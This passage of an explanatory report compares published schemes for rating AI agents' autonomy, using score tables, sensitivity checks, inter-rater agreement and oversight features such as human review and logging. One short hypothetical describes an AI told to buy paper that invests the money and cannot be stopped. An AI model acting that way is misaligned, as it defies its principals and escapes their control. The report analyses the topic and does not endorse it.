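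People can also supervise an agent after it has finished. Programmers often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody can review before it joins the main program. Amplifying found no human reviewer for 54.5% of the 268 pull requests it examined, all by coding agents and merged into significant projects in July and August 2026. People had reviewed 79.5% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests but only 44.4% of Claude Code's, though these figures come from smaller samples and the projects may have had different rules. Still, two agents with the same approval setting can differ in directness because one team reads the code before using it and the other doesn't.

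Feng and his co-authors warn against overstating the importance of an approval step. Suppose a company's safety test measures whether an agent can earn money by itself. An L5 agent succeeds, while an L4 agent fails because it needs one click from its user. If users would readily click, the two agents pose similar risks.

### Claude Code at work and at rest

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* includes published scores for Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, and for ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Pro.

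| Dimension | Claude Code, engaged | Claude Code, idle | ChatGPT, engaged | ChatGPT, idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Temporal persistence | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Environmental agency | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Social agency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Creative agency | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-awareness | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Goal formation | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2.29 | 0.57 | 1.57 | 0.86 |

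When both are engaged, Claude Code scores higher on average but doesn't dominate ChatGPT, because ChatGPT scores higher for temporal persistence. When both are idle, ChatGPT dominates Claude Code. This only seems to contradict the one ordering that held under every other scheme, because the ChatGPT in this table can run scheduled tasks and do research overnight. A text-only chatbot without such features would do nothing while idle, so it could not dominate Claude Code.

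Changing one score by one level would change the result for engaged systems. Claude Code scores 1 for temporal persistence, but the AI Agent Index records that it has a hierarchy of memory files. If a rater gave it a 2 for those files, it would dominate ChatGPT when engaged.

### What a difference of one level can change

Raters could easily differ by a level on many of these scores. Moving one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 16 published scores up or down by one level changes at least one of the six pairwise results in 8 of the 32 possible cases.

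Moving AlphaGo to A.4, as a rater who looked only at its play might do, is one of the eight, because Claude would no longer dominate AlphaGo. Moving Waymo to G.3 is another, and would put Waymo above both Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 even with generality included. Waymo over AlphaGo is the only published ranking that no single change can undo.

Without generality, 6 of the 24 possible changes affect a result. Waymo's lead over Claude is vulnerable because they tie on goal complexity. If a rater put Waymo at GC.3 or Claude at GC.5, neither would dominate.

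A simple model gives a sense of the scale of the problem. Suppose a second rater disagrees with each score 20% of the time, always by one level and equally often in each direction, and that the disagreements are independent. The chance that each ranking survives is then:

| Ranking | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|
| Waymo over AlphaGo | 98% |
| Claude over AlphaGo | 83% |
| Claude over ChatGPT-3.5 | 80% |
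| Waymo over Claude, without generality | 80% |

The 20% is an assumption, since nobody has published a rate of disagreement for these scores. Real raters' errors would also be correlated across dimensions. For example, someone who thinks of driving as a single task might give Waymo lower scores for both autonomy and generality.

The coding agent's position is even more sensitive to a change in one score under the schemes without levels. Raising its goal-directedness score from medium to high would make it dominate all four other systems on Chan and colleagues' characteristics. Raising its independent execution score from medium to high would do the same under OpenAI's scheme. Either change is easy to defend for an agent that works from a good set of tests.

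The coding agent's ranking above the text-only chatbot is much more robust. With automatic approval on, changing a single rating by one step never reverses it under any of the five schemes. The closest case is under Aguirre's scheme, where a rater who thought the coding agent too specialised to be strong in generality would leave the two unranked.

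## Why the schemes differ

Different schemes rank AlphaGo and a Waymo car in different orders, although there is no dispute about what either system does. The schemes probably differ because they serve different purposes, have assessors score different objects, and rest on different ideas of agency. Purpose explains many of the differences between the lists of dimensions, while the object scored explains many of the conflicting levels.

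### What each scheme is for

| Purpose | Scheme | What the purpose explains | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating harms | Chan and colleagues | Long-term planning, because some harms take years to appear | The lack of a dimension for the size of the impact |
| Assigning responsibility | Shavit and colleagues | Independent execution, because someone must answer for steps nobody watched | Environmental complexity, which says little about who is at fault |
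| Matching rules to kinds of agent | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Generality, because a broad agent needs rules in many sectors | Levels of goal complexity that depend on subgoals |
| Restricting dangerous systems | Aguirre | Generality, which spares narrow systems such as driverless cars | The lack of a dimension for goals |
| Tracking progress to AGI | Morris and colleagues | Performance | Autonomy, which they keep out of their definition of AGI |
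| Designing products | *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Autonomy, because designers choose the user's controls | The lack of levels for tools, which designers also choose |
| Making research comparable | Bent | Learning, because a system that learned from earlier trials may outperform a fresh copy | The lack of a dimension for breadth |

OpenAI's dimensions fit its purpose poorly. Shavit and colleagues wanted developers, deployers and users to agree on what each should do to prevent harm. In their example of the unwanted plane ticket to Japan, the developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have refused to delegate spending, and the airline could have asked a human to confirm.

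But responsibility can shift while an agent's scores on all four components stay the same. Shavit and colleagues note that if a medical agent makes diagnoses in a hospital, more responsibility may fall on the doctor using it, whereas if the public uses it as a consumer app, more may fall on the app's developer.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to use goal complexity to judge how hard it is to check an agent's work, but their levels depend mostly on how far a goal breaks down into subgoals. AlphaGo is only at GC.2, yet many people who saw its move 37 thought it was a mistake. A scale designed only for this purpose would measure how long an expert needs to judge the result.

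Schemes with the same purpose can have different dimensions, so purpose does not determine the dimensions. Aguirre wanted to stop people losing control of AI, as did Bengio and colleagues, but Aguirre graded generality and Bengio's group graded goal-directedness. The scheme from ExxonMobil's researchers and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a July 2026 scheme, both help organisations decide how to control their own agents, but ExxonMobil's has one scale for capability and one for permission, while TrustX has twelve dimensions of risk.

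### Model, system or deployment

Morris and colleagues score what an AI could do, even if its developer never lets it act alone. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* scores what a system's design makes possible, regardless of its permissions. *Separating Capability from Permission*, the ExxonMobil paper, scores permissions separately.

One of ExxonMobil's systems, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data, shows how far these scores can diverge. The researchers rate its capability at C4, which would allow autonomy up to A4, but they deploy it at A3, with a person supervising, because an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other data. They say A2 would also work, with the system recommending repairs and people carrying them out. An assessor could therefore score its autonomy as 4, 3 or 2, depending on whether they consider what its capability allows, how it is deployed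 now or the more cautious deployment.

The assessor also has to decide whether to score each agent or the whole system. In ExxonMobil's system, a supervisor divides the work among several agents. Each agent is at C3, but together they can turn a request to "find and fix data gaps" into a series of steps, which puts the whole system at C4. TrustX gives a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member, a rule that would leave ExxonMobil's system at C3 if it were applied to capability.

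A single profile can also combine scores for different objects. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, generality mostly reflects the model, efficacy depends heavily on tools and surroundings, and autonomy depends partly on supervision. This helps explain why their autonomy levels are hard to apply to an agent that could work alone but has to ask permission. But differences in the object scored don't explain every disagreement. Shavit et al. and Chan et al. both score whole systems, but only Shavit et al. include breadth as a dimension.

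### What an inspector can learn from the code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an assessor can learn about a system without testing its model, by inspecting the *orchestration code*, the program that passes text between a language model, its tools and the user. It grades "decision autonomy", the ability to implement decisions without human oversight, and explicitly leaves aside broader ideas of agenticness.

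The scheme has five attributes, each with three levels, grouped into two categories. *Impact* covers the actions an agent can take and the environment it runs in. *Oversight* covers how the code organises the agent's work, when the agent consults a human, and whether people can see what it is doing.

Cihon and colleagues tried the scheme on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers rated each application and then agreed on final ratings. The fifth column counts the applications at the lower, middle and higher levels, and the last column shows how closely the raters agreed.

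| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Sealed off from the host computer | Access to the internet and host computer | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on exchanges | No limit | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
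| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

An inspector can read many of these levels from settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". The applications Langflow and GPT-Academic can both run any code, reach the internet and the host computer, and continue without a set limit, but GPT-Academic always consults its user and Langflow never does. Testing the language model alone would not reveal that difference.

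Code inspection also costs little, and the agent can't do damage because it isn't running. But replacing a weak model with a much better one would leave the score unchanged. The method also misses behaviour that appears only when the system runs. Even the setting for human input can mislead, because an agent that consults its user may direct several other agents that never do.

Observability is an odd thing to count towards autonomy. Deleting an agent's logs makes the agent harder to supervise but doesn't let it decide anything more for itself. Cihon and colleagues include observability because they want to inform governance, so their purpose shaped this scheme as well.

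They measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cihon and colleagues call the overall kappa of 0.64 substantial. The low kappa for actions, 0.30, probably understates how consistent the raters were, because eight of the ten applications ended up at the same level, and raters who give nearly everything the same rating will often agree by chance.

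If the raters used each level about as often as it appears in the final ratings, chance agreement on actions would be 68%. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that two raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for orchestration, which has the highest kappa, gives about 80% agreement. A fairer test of the actions scale would include more systems that can only talk or use preset tools.

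### Delegation, goals and freedom

Delegation is the oldest of the three ideas of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that people delegate when they lack the skill to do a task themselves or when delegating is more efficient. Lack of skill makes some underspecification unavoidable, because a client who knows no law can't tell a lawyer how to argue the case. Delegation also fits Chan and colleagues' decision to leave out generality, because a bookkeeper doesn't need unrelated skills to be a client's agent.

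On a second view, an agent is something that pursues goals, whether or not anyone delegated them. On a third view, agency is freedom from control. The three views differ most clearly when a system disobeys. Suppose an office tells an AI system to buy paper, and the system invests the money instead. It has failed as a delegate, but it may still be very effective at pursuing goals, and if nobody can stop it, it is freer than an obedient system.

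The idea behind a scheme is clearest in the highest levels of its scales. Shavit and colleagues generally assume that humans set the goals, so their ideal agent is an excellent delegate. Presgraves's top level, "Sovereign", is for a system that sets its own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine three ideas. Their autonomy levels refer to a principal, they define autonomy as acting without external control, and their highest level of goal complexity includes generating goals without limit.

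These ideas explain the highest levels of the scales better than they explain the choice of dimensions. Chan et al. and Shavit et al. both think largely in terms of delegation, but their lists of dimensions have little in common. Bent, however, sees "significant overlap" between the lists and matches directness of impact with independent execution. The match is poor, because an agent that buys the wrong thing without asking is high on directness and low on independent execution.

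### Are the schemes rivals?

There is a good case that the schemes serve different purposes. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that people define agenticness differently for different purposes, and Bent describes the 2025 scheme as complementing Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making several choices. These include where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the cause of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A Waymo car, for example, sometimes asks remote staff for help. The system depends on people outside it if it is only the car, but not if it includes the staff.

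The paper calls these choices arbitrary, but that seems too strong when someone has a purpose for making them. An engineer testing the driving software has a reason to draw the boundary around the car, while a lawyer for an injured pedestrian has a reason to include the whole company.

Bent argues the opposite, that the field needs a standard meaning for "agent". Without one, researchers may test very different systems under the same name, and policymakers may rely on incomplete definitions. Bent argues that the present vagueness already does more harm than a stricter definition might do by excluding useful research. Bent adds that no one has to impose new terms, because researchers can adopt them voluntarily if they prove useful.

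Complaints about the word "agent" are much older than AI. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the judge Lord Herschell, who wrote in 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". Lawyers have still been able to work with it. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, Wooldridge and Jennings joked in 1995 that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed their field just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed mainstream AI. AI has progressed without an agreed definition of intelligence.

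Vagueness does cause problems for users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. But a standard definition of "agent" wouldn't specify a particular agent's permissions, which users need to know to judge whether it will spend their money.

Bent's most practical recommendation, which works with any scheme, is that researchers state which dimensions they are addressing and to what degree, and that test designers state which dimensions their tests measure. This takes care, because a dimension's name can vary even within one paper. Bent's abstract calls one of the five dimensions "goal complexity", while the rest of the paper mostly calls it "goal-directed behaviour".

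A single meaning of "autonomy" matters most in a law or contract, because legal duties can depend on the score. A law might impose duties on "highly autonomous" systems and let companies choose the scheme. A company whose coding agent asks for approval by default could then choose Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, under which the agent's autonomy is about A.2. Under Aguirre's scheme, the same agent would count as strong in autonomy because a user can easily switch the approvals off.

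With TrustX, an organisation can use several scales for different purposes. Assessors record an agency class based on Bommarito and colleagues' six properties. The class describes how agentic the system is but doesn't affect its risk tier. The tier depends on the twelve risk dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3, and on the user-role level from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A score of 3 on any risk dimension or an autonomy level of L5 makes the system high-risk.

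An assistant that only answers questions about confidential patient records could therefore be high-risk because of its data, even though it has minimal agency. An agent that sorts holiday photos could have all six properties and be medium-risk, if it asks permission before each action and the user can undo everything it does.

Agency is still relevant to risk. TrustX counts autonomy both as a risk dimension and as a user-role level, and also scores what an agent has authority to do. It leaves out only the overall class, which would add little to these more specific scores.

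### Do independent raters agree?

A scheme is of little use if two careful people get different results from it. No published test appears to show whether independent raters agree when they use any of the seven main schemes. Presgraves was the only rater, Bent called the published ratings illustrative, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that validating measures for their dimensions remains a significant task. ExxonMobil's researchers want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions, but leave checking this to future work. The AI Agent Index reports an error rate, but that rate mostly covers other kinds of information.

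Cihon and colleagues' pilot is the closest evidence, and it covers only ten applications and a narrower idea of autonomy. Three other studies used related scales, though none of them rated AI systems:

- In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers coded developers' written answers about how much AI autonomy they would accept, on five levels. Their weighted kappa, a version that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.94.
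- In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders judged how much 20 people had delegated to AI while working, also on five levels. They chose the same level half the time and were never more than one level apart, for a weighted kappa of 0.65.
- In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI experts judged what level of human involvement was feasible for various work tasks. Their agreement was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

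The measures differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but their order is plausible. Raters agreed most when they only had to interpret a written answer, less when they had to judge observed behaviour, and least when they had to estimate what was possible. If the same holds for AI systems, assessors should agree more easily on an agent's permissions than on what it could do.

If raters disagreed half the time, always by one level, some rankings of agentic profiles would be much less reliable. The simple model used earlier for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores assumed disagreement 20% of the time, which gave an 80% chance that a second rater would also rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ChatGPT-3.5. At 50%, that chance falls to about 56%. The chance that a second rater would also rank Waymo above AlphaGo is still about 88%, because the gaps between their scores are larger.
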